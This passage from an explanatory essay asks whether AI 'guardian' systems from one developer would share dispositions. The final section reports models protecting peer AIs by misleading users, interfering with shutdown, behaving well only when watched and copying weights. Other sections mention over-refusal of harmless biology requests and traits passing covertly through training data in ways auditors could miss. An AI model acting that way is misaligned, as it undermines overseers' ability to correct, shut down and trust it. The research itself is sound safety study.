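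Models from all seven developers played similarly in auctions and coordination games. But their cooperation rates across the ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does.

The published rates support a weaker claim. Affonso did not formally test the stronger one because each company had too few models. The larger and smaller models also faced different opponents. The larger ones played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, while the smaller ones also played against one another.

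| Developer | Cooperation, larger models | Cooperation, smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69.0–71.5% (4 models) | 39.3–39.8% (2 models) |
| OpenAI | 23.0–53.7% (3 models) | 1.5–50.3% (5 models) |
| Google | 35.7–56.2% (2 models) | 8.3–56.8% (4 models) |

Among these 20 models, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation, and the split between larger and smaller models accounts for about 38%. Some of the variance associated with size probably reflects how often opponents defected. About half of the decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed an opponent's defection, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6, and both models rarely cooperate after a defection.

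Anthropic's four larger models stand out because they fall within 2.5 points of one another and all cooperated more than any larger model from OpenAI or Google.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can still behave differently in the last round. A player can then defect without fear of retaliation, much as a guardian could if it knew that nobody would audit a decision. The four Anthropic models had similar averages, and three of them still cooperated 56–59% of the time in the last round, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61% to 32%. Google's two larger models both dropped to zero, although their overall rates were 20 points apart.

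Affonso also compared the explanations that models gave for their moves. The method turns each explanation into a list of word frequencies and averages these for each model. It then gives each model a silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the model's average distance from its own company's other models and $b$ is its average distance from other companies' models. A positive score means that the model sounds more like its siblings than like outsiders. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, and the overall score was almost exactly zero. Models from different companies were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company. Without Anthropic, that ratio fell to 1.0, so among the remaining models, having the same developer made no difference to how similar the explanations were.

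*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026), a later study of statistics exams, found much the same pattern. It compared the wording of 15 models' explanations on 90 questions, using a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1. Pairs from the same company averaged 0.510 and pairs from different companies 0.481. Anthropic's three models averaged 0.614 with one another. OpenAI's models were no more similar to one another than to Anthropic's, and xAI's were less similar to one another than to any other company's. Both studies measured vocabulary, so they are better evidence of a house style than of shared values.

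### Consistent rankings, mixed models

The most important disposition in the running example is deferring to a supposed supervisor. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits, including several kinds of sycophancy. Each question was a short passage with a blank, and the model chose among five ways to fill it, ranging from one end of the trait to the other.

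On 14 of the traits, one end of the scale is a recognised fault, such as deferring to authority or treating a well-supported claim and a weak one as equals. Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete data on each of these and measured how consistent the rankings were, using Kendall's $W$. With $n$ developers and an average rank of $\bar R_i$ for developer $i$,

$$W = \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)} \sum_i \left(\bar R_i - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

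$W$ is 1 if the developers rank in the same order on every trait and 0 if their average ranks are all equal. The average ranks were 1.64 for Anthropic (fewest faults), 2.29 for OpenAI, 2.79 for Mistral, 3.79 for Google and 4.50 for Meta. These ranks give $W = 0.527$, whereas random rankings on 14 traits would average about 0.07. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 traits, and Meta came last on 10.

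The remaining traits were leanings with no correct answer, such as a model's attitude to existing institutions. For the three with complete data, $W$ was 0.289, slightly below the average of 0.33 expected from random rankings. Three traits are too few to rule out a pattern, but this test gives no sign that a company's models lean consistently in one direction.

The 14 traits overlap, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Five are forms of sycophancy, and one trait appears twice, with its scale reversed the second time. $W$ also does not measure how far apart the companies' scores are. On deference to authority, Anthropic averaged 1.59 on the five-point scale, and the highest company averages were 1.94.

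On most traits, models from the same company differed from one another about as much as the company averages did. Meta ranked poorly largely because of one small model with 8 billion parameters. On false balance, which means giving weak claims equal weight, a larger Llama model did better than every Anthropic model. On the four traits Bosnjakovic broke down by model, Anthropic's three models stayed within 0.22 points of one another, while Meta's differed by 0.51 to 1.19 points. Bosnjakovic therefore uses the developer to make a first guess about how a model will behave and recommends testing the actual model.

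### One specification, many answers

The written specification is the most obvious thing that separately trained guardians would share, but it settles less than one might expect. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 user requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers counted a request as high-disagreement if the models' scores on either value had a standard deviation of at least 1.5.

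After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly and 20,790 on which Anthropic's five did. OpenAI trains all its models to comply with one detailed public specification. In a sample of the requests that divided those models, all five failed a compliance check on 5.1%, compared with 1.1% of requests in general. The specification itself often caused these failures. For example, models must assume that users mean well under one principle and withhold risky information under others, so any answer to some requests violates one or the other. Three guardians with identical written rules could therefore handle the same kind of ambiguous case in three different ways.

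OpenAI's models can also depart from the specification in the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues read the specification as allowing such an essay, because it tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. If they are right, the refusals are a modest real example of a shared disposition that the models' written instructions don't contain, and a set of guardian AIs might have such dispositions too.

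Where models disagreed, each company's models had recognisable priorities. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others did, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, and Google's and xAI's more often expressed emotional depth. Google and xAI had only one model each, so we can't tell whether models from either company are consistent with each other. Other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, followed no clear company pattern, although some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers give these values less thought when they shape a model's character. The categories may suit Claude better than its rivals, because they come from a study of Claude's conversations and a Claude model identified the values in each answer.

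Their suspicion would also explain a contrast between the two earlier studies. In Bosnjakovic's tests, new major versions from four companies showed less of a fault than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Every large developer has reason to reduce sycophancy, which users and journalists notice, but few customers would notice a change in how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma. A disposition that matters only to guardians might drift in the same way.

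### Habits outside any specification

Models from the same developer share some habits even in text that no specification covers. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models from four families an opening such as "Actually," and let them continue. They left out the formatting that normally signals a conversation, because models tend to respond to it by asking what the user wants. More than half of the output from OpenAI's open models was programming or mathematics. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature, DeepSeek's wrote about religion more than the others did, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because Alibaba had trained them on many exams.

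Models in the same family chose similar topics, except at DeepSeek. OpenAI's two models differ in size, so they can't have identical weights, yet their mixes of topics scored 0.94 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier given a single text identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time. Some models within a family probably share a base model, which would make the family easier to recognise.

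Meta's models look alike on this test, although they varied widely in how they handled pressure and evidence. A company's models can evidently share one trait and still differ in another. The shared trait may also have little to do with ability. OpenAI's open models almost never wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou note that these models don't necessarily do worse on legal tests.

### Uniform guardians and changeable ones

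Of the companies in these studies, Anthropic comes closest to giving all its models one character. Affonso suggests that this comes from Anthropic's training method, in which a model revises and grades answers against written principles, but none of the evidence can confirm this. OpenAI also trains its models on a written specification, so having such a document isn't enough to make models alike. Some of the similarity may also come from shared weights, but Anthropic doesn't disclose which of its models share a base model.

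The contrast is clearest when a company updates a model. All the models in this table played against the same fixed opponents in Affonso's cooperation games.

| Update | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 35.7% |

If the three guardians came from a developer whose models are this consistent, auditors who tested the network guardian would learn something about the other two, and most of it would probably still hold after an update. But if the developer's models shared a tendency to be too easily swayed by confident supervisors, all three guardians would be likely to have it, and the next versions might too.

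A developer with less consistent models would produce guardians that differ more, and an attacker who had fooled one might fail with another. But these differences would be unplanned, and any update could erase them, so auditors would have to start again after each one. Accidental variety gives some protection while it lasts, but it is a poor basis for a system that has to work for years.

### From test questions to a guardian's job

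All these tests used general-purpose models in ordinary or artificial situations. Affonso's models had no system prompt, the standing instructions that would tell a guardian what its job is. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not do so at scale. We therefore don't know whether four models that cooperate equally often in a game with no system prompt would still behave alike if their instructions told them to protect a power grid. The only stakes were points, so a wrong move had no real consequences.

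Choosing a phrase to fill a blank is even further from a guardian's work, and Bosnjakovic has not established that the scores predict behaviour outside the test. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, so Bosnjakovic hid the important blank among decoys. Removing the decoys hardly changed the average scores. That could mean the models weren't adjusting their answers to the test, or that the decoys didn't fool them.

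The systems a developer adds around a model can affect its behavior as much as the model's own character. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than usual, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Claude 4 Sonnet behaved differently, mainly because Anthropic had attached a separate safety filter to Opus. A DNA guardian would almost certainly have its own filters, which could make it behave very differently from a network guardian made by the same company.

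Guardians may also fall outside the process that makes a company's models consistent. Anthropic wrote its constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, for its mainline, general-access models, and acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The models that looked so uniform in these studies were all general-access. A guardian would be specialised, so it might have less of the company's usual character.

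## Can a trait pass from one guardian to another through training data?

OpenAI's goblins were visible in the text, so anyone who reused that text as training data could have searched for them and deleted them. But a trait can also pass between models through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. One guardian might pick up a bad habit during its own post-training and pass it on to the others this way, so guardians could come to share a trait even after their training had diverged.

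### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same model, on them. The student was never given the instruction about owls, but it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

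The effect can be large. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they told the teacher to prefer cats, the student named the cat in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0% before training. The figure was 19.2% with a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats.

Transfer is also uneven. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in an open Qwen model only when the trait was a preference for cats, penguins, pandas or phoenixes. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central result, but reports that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, with no effect at all in Ministral.

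Early attempts to pass a trait between different base models mostly failed. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls, since another capable model should have been able to decode it. The pattern seems to pass on the owl trait mainly to a model with the same internals as the teacher.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights, and the core of the argument is short. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for an input $x$. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training then moves it by a small step $\Delta$. Its outputs change by approximately $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing

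$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)\big\|^2.$$

At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is $-J^\top J\Delta$, so a gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether that is towards the teacher, take the inner product with $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A small enough step therefore moves the student closer to the teacher, unless the teacher's training left its outputs on $x$ unchanged, in which case the student moves no further away. This holds whatever $x$ is about, so it applies to lists of numbers as well as to questions about owls.

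The student also tends to pick up what the teacher learned. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step that reduced some loss $L$, then $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$, and the student's step changes $L$ by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is never positive.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Its "number" output is $a+b$ and its "owl" output is $a$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to copy only the number output, gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ by 0.05 each, so the student's owl output rises too. A student with different wiring, whose number output is $b-a$, copies the same rise by lowering $a$ by 0.05 and raising $b$ by 0.05, so its owl output falls. Between unrelated models, then, the trait may or may not transfer, depending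 on whether it happens to have similar side effects on the numbers in both.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the principle in a small image-recognition network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student that copied only those three outputs classified more than half of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had the student's exact weights plus an instruction. Blank and colleagues studied a similar teacher that was told to love cats. They measured the average change this instruction caused in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model as it reads. Adding that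 fixed change, known as a steering vector, to a model without the instruction largely reproduced the teacher's effect on students. Adding a fixed vector is mathematically much like changing a few of the model's weights, so a teacher with an instruction is fairly close to the kind of teacher the theorem assumes.

When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Training had put a similar vector into the student, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helps predict which traits will pass. Steering produced no preference in Qwen for four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and its students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

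### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this restriction causes the effect. In its Qwen experiments, students named the cat 39.0% of the time at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256. The preference for owls peaked at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights freely, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

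Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found an exception in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, working mainly with Pythia-160M, a very small base model made for research. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, a standard optimizer, passed on nothing at any of the eight learning rates they tried. Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did pass on a preference once they tuned its learning rate, but it also damaged the student's general language ability. They cite other work in which full fine-tuning transferred a trait using far more than their 10,000 examples. So LoRA isn't necessary, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is much easier to get with it. A developer who fully fine-tunes a guardian on a modest dataset probably runs less risk of passing on a trait than one who uses LoRA.

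Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. The student named the cat 39.0% of the time when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, Qwen's default. When tested with no system prompt, it did so 2.6% of the time, and with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, 1.0%. They take this as a sign of fragility, which is fair for a general chatbot. It is less reassuring for a guardian, which would probably have the same standing instructions in training and deployment. The trait could be active in deployment but disappear when auditors tested the guardian with their own prompt.

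### Can it cross between unrelated models?

Blank and colleagues ran the full experiment in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, which come from different developers, using cats, dogs and tigers. The largest increase in how often the student named the animal was 1.3 percentage points, and in four of the six cases the rate fell. Transfer also failed between different sizes of Qwen. The 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the rate by 65.7 points in a copy of itself, but changed it by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in four larger and smaller students.

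Tang and colleagues searched much more widely, varying what the teacher and student had in common and trying many combinations of training settings for each pair. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control for that pair of models did. The table shows their results for number lists.

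| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
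| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The medians cover only the runs that beat every control. For pairs with different starting weights and data order, that leaves out 81% of runs, so 0.8 points is the typical gain among the successes, while a typical run didn't stand out from the controls. The 2.5-point median in the last row describes an even smaller selection of runs, so it doesn't mean that a trait passes more easily between architectures than between two versions of Pythia. Still, the pairs with different starting weights and data order beat every control in 5,010 of about 27,000 runs, far more than chance would explain, since chance alone would produce more than 586 successes only one time in twenty.

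"Starting weights" in the table are the random numbers a model has before pretraining. The theorem applies only if the weights are identical when the student begins to copy, so only the first row comes close to meeting its conditions. In Tang and colleagues' OLMo experiments, sharing those random numbers made no detectable difference. Three guardians fine-tuned from one base model share all of pretraining, which should put them nearer to the first row than to any other. Blank and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this in two versions of OLMo-3 with different post-training. Steering one version with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting the numbers the other wrote under the same trait, although the benefit was smaller than on its own numbers. They didn't test whether the trait itself would pass between the two.

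The null result and the table conflict less than they seem to. Blank and colleagues tried one standard recipe on chat models, while Tang and colleagues looked for any recipe that worked on small base models, and their strongest results between different Pythia models often needed long training that harmed the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a later, intermediate result from fine-tuning a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same million number lists, all written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student went from naming the cat in none of 1,000 answers to naming it in a few percent, while the Qwen student reached 57–80%. Number lists can evidently carry a trait to an unrelated model, but only weakly.

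Guardians would exchange more than numbers, though. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also lists earlier studies in which a trait passed between model families through ordinary prose. In one of them, the trait passed to a different model more readily through prose than through numbers.

Traits can also pass through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues used it to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing bears from the text didn't prevent the transfer, because the teacher could still assign "bear" a high probability. When the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities being matched, the transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between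 different models therefore came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which a text filter can't detect, rather than from a hidden pattern in unrelated words.

### From favourite animals to values

A favourite animal is a convenient trait to study because it is harmless and easy to measure, and has no plausible connection with lists of numbers. But it is very different from a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always like the animal in question, so the experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has acquired only the concept. A student that has acquired only the concept of an owl might name the owl whatever the question.

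Some evidence counts against that reading. Blank and colleagues note that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the teacher's animal gained 29–47 points on questions about favourites but less than 2 points on prompts such as "The capital of France is". The students had learned something fairly specific about liking. But none of them had to give anything up for the sake of an animal, and a guardian's values matter most when they conflict with its mandate.

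Other experiments use traits closer to a guardian's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an AI agent picked up its teacher's preference for an unsafe action, even though it trained only on records of safe behaviour from which researchers had removed telltale keywords. Distillation from a harmless teacher also had some effect, but once the agents could investigate before acting, only the unsafe teacher's effect remained. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes students that picked up hidden quirks from their teachers and could describe them in detail. Filtering out examples of the quirk did not significantly change how often the students confessed to it. Skills can pass as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model got better at counting letters by training on a more skilled copy's answers to general instructions.

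If Blank and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the traits most likely to pass are those that correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. Other researchers have found such directions for refusing requests and for adopting a persona. A general readiness to trust anyone who sounds like a supervisor might well correspond to one too. A rule such as "pause competitors' training runs but leave our own alone" is more complicated, and none of these experiments shows that such a rule can pass through unrelated data.

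A trait may also change in transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a teacher with one favourite affected a student's probabilities for 30 possible answers. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" by a larger factor than its probability of saying "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite still gained the most about seven times as often as chance would predict with 30 candidates, and the other answers that gained tended to be similar to it. An auditor who knew that the DNA guardian trusted messages from supervisors too readily would therefore need to check the network guardian for both that fault and related ones, such as trusting messages from other guardians too readily.

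### Where guardians would be exposed

In the running example, the developer might distil all three guardians from one general teacher model to save money. Any trait of the teacher could then reach all three. The risk is greatest if the guardians start from the teacher's own base model. Smaller guardians with a different base model would probably pick up less from the teacher's written answers, but on-policy distillation could still pass on a lot.

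The guardians might also pick up traits from one another. Suppose the network guardian writes incident reports, and the developer fine-tunes the training guardian on them every month so that it can recognise stolen computing power. If the network guardian has become too trusting of supervisors, the training guardian may become too trusting as well, even if the developer deletes every mention of supervisors from the reports. The evidence here concerns training, so a guardian that only reads another guardian's report, without any update to its weights, does not face this risk.

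Repeated updates wouldn't necessarily eliminate the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each student becomes the next teacher, and finds that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly.

Rewriting the reports before training might help. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But the choice of rewriter matters. Blank and colleagues passed a preference for tigers to a Llama model through paraphrases written by a teacher with that preference. Shuffling is not always enough either. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then drew new lists at random from those frequencies alone. The new lists retained 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

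A test of transfer in one direction is weak evidence about transfer in the other. With on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer who found that nothing passed from the training guardian to the network guardian would still have to test the reverse.

The timing of an audit also matters. Training algorithms such as AdamW keep a running average of recent gradients, which influences later updates. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only this average from a model that had trained on an owl-lover's numbers into one that had not. The copying left the second model's weights and outputs unchanged, but they began to change as it trained on unrelated data. Xu also continued training models that had trained on the owl-lover's numbers, in different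 ways. Depending on the later data, the same exposure made a preference for owls stronger, weaker or hardly different. The models were small and the runs short, but the results suggest that auditors should test a guardian again after its next few updates, even if it passed immediately after training on another guardian's reports.

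## Do shared dispositions amount to a common objective?

A guardian could pick up a tendency from its base model, from its developer's methods or from another guardian's reports. Even if all three guardians share the tendency, they have a common objective only if it steers them towards the same outcome.

### How three narrow decisions could serve one preference

Suppose the guardians in the running example all lean slightly towards more monitoring, although none of their mandates requires it. Each guardian regularly faces borderline cases in which two actions score equally under its mandate. The formula for penalised training implies that the lean it inherited from the base model then determines which action it chooses.

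| Guardian | Borderline case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| DNA guardian | A small laboratory orders a harmless-looking sequence with incomplete paperwork | Holds the order until the laboratory agrees to share its inventory records |
| Network guardian | An old hospital scanner sends unusual traffic | Disconnects the scanner until the hospital fits a logging device |
| Training guardian | A data centre's weekly report is late | Pauses the training run until the centre installs live reporting |

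An official who reviewed any one of these decisions would probably find it lawful and sensible. Together, the decisions give the guardians a view into laboratories, hospitals and data centres that no government approved, even though the guardians never exchanged a message.

Unrelated quirks would partly cancel out, because one guardian might lean towards monitoring and another away from it. A shared lean adds up, even when it is too small to notice in any one guardian. Suppose an unbiased guardian would choose extra monitoring in half of its borderline cases, and these three choose it in 60%. An auditor who checks 50 of one guardian's cases should find about 30 such choices instead of 25, but an unbiased guardian would reach 30 by chance about one time in ten. If the auditor pools 50 cases from each guardian, the total should be about 90 instead of 75, which unbiased guardians would reach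 by chance only about one time in a hundred.

The guardians might still have only a habit, such as holding things up when in doubt, that happens to increase monitoring. A case where the habit conflicts with the goal of monitoring can distinguish the two. Suppose a laboratory will share its records only if its order ships today. A guardian with a habit of holding orders would hold this one, but a guardian that favoured monitoring would ship it. If guardians hold orders when that increases monitoring and ship them when shipping does, that is good evidence of a goal.

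A goal should also persist when the wording or setting changes, when instructions oppose it, and when pursuing it makes the guardian worse at its job. Finally, the guardians must pursue the same outcome. If each one acts to keep itself running, they share a disposition but have three separate goals, and could compete for the same computers. If each one acts to keep their shared base model in use, its actions also advance the others' goal.

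### Preferences in forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim that present models have goals of their own. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, to get a probability for each choice. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

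They then gave each outcome an average score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and adjusted these to fit the model's choices. The predicted chance that the model picks outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If two outcomes have scores one point apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should pick the higher-scoring one about 76% of the time. When the formula fits well, a single noisy ranking accounts for the choices. "Preference" here means only such a pattern of choices, whatever lies behind it.

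The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Small models often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. Larger models also came closer to scoring a gamble at the average score of its prizes, as a consistent decision-maker would. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

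Mazeika and colleagues also compared every pair of models and found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their scores. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, though they did not test this. If they are right, buying guardians from rival developers might not prevent a common objective.

Much of the convergence in models' preferences may reflect common sense. Almost any capable model will rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. A long list of such comparisons would make models look alike even if their preferences differed on every contentious question.

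Some of the specific preferences are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models showed a stronger preference against future changes in their values, which would be worrying in a guardian, though Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. Larger models also showed a stronger preference against gaining power by coercion, which is more reassuring.

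### Do the preferences hold up?

Mazeika and colleagues found that rewording or translating the questions made little difference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking was nearly the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The implied exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest.

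Animal welfare, human life and the AI's self-preservation were the least stable subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. An auditor who used only one of these settings could have been alarmed or satisfied, depending on which one they used.

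These results suggest that guardians built on one base model could have quite different preferences on these subjects, because they do different jobs. However, a task can also move models in the same direction. In a second experiment, on how models rank countries, all five models shifted towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they had no task. Three guardians with similar official-sounding instructions might likewise shift together.

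In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model has a single ranking of options. They had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single set of scores explains such a cycle. Assuming that a model picks one of several rankings at random and then follows it often fitted the choices better than assuming a single ranking. Two guardians whose average preferences differ could still share one of these rankings, and auditors who compared only the averages could miss it.

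This evidence has two weaknesses. First, it took almost five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which are a matter of fact, so several rankings may reflect muddled knowledge rather than several sets of values. Second, Chawla and colleagues' general test assumes that every option is equally noisy. *Utility Engineering* lets the noise vary between outcomes, so a ranking with uneven noise can fail the test even if it has no cycles.

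A more basic doubt is whether these preferences affect anything besides the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. Scores fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

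| What Zhou and Ackerman varied | How often that version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Plainly harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse when something in the prompt led them to, but their own preferences made no reliable difference. In the last row, however, the models did worse work for harmful causes, probably because of their post-training, so some values do affect the quality of their work.

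Predictions from stated preferences also fail in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that stated preferences depend on how researchers ask the question.

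Measured preferences fall well short of a common objective. Models' broad preferences are stable, but the details change with the task, and models don't work harder for what they say they prefer. This is only partly reassuring for guardians, because deciding whether to hold or release a DNA order is more like answering "A" or "B" than like writing a better essay. A preference too weak to motivate effort could still change a borderline decision. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences did predict what models advised about donations and which requests they refused.

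### Models that protect their peers

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026) provides better evidence of goals that persist against instructions. Potter and colleagues gave eight models from six companies tasks that could lead to the shutdown of another AI. Nobody told the models to protect it. The only information they had about it was that it existed and how it had behaved towards them.

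All eight models sometimes protected the other AI at the expense of their assigned task. They gave misleading information, interfered with the shutdown, complied only when they expected monitoring, or tried to save a copy of the other AI. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, and more for cooperative ones. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present.

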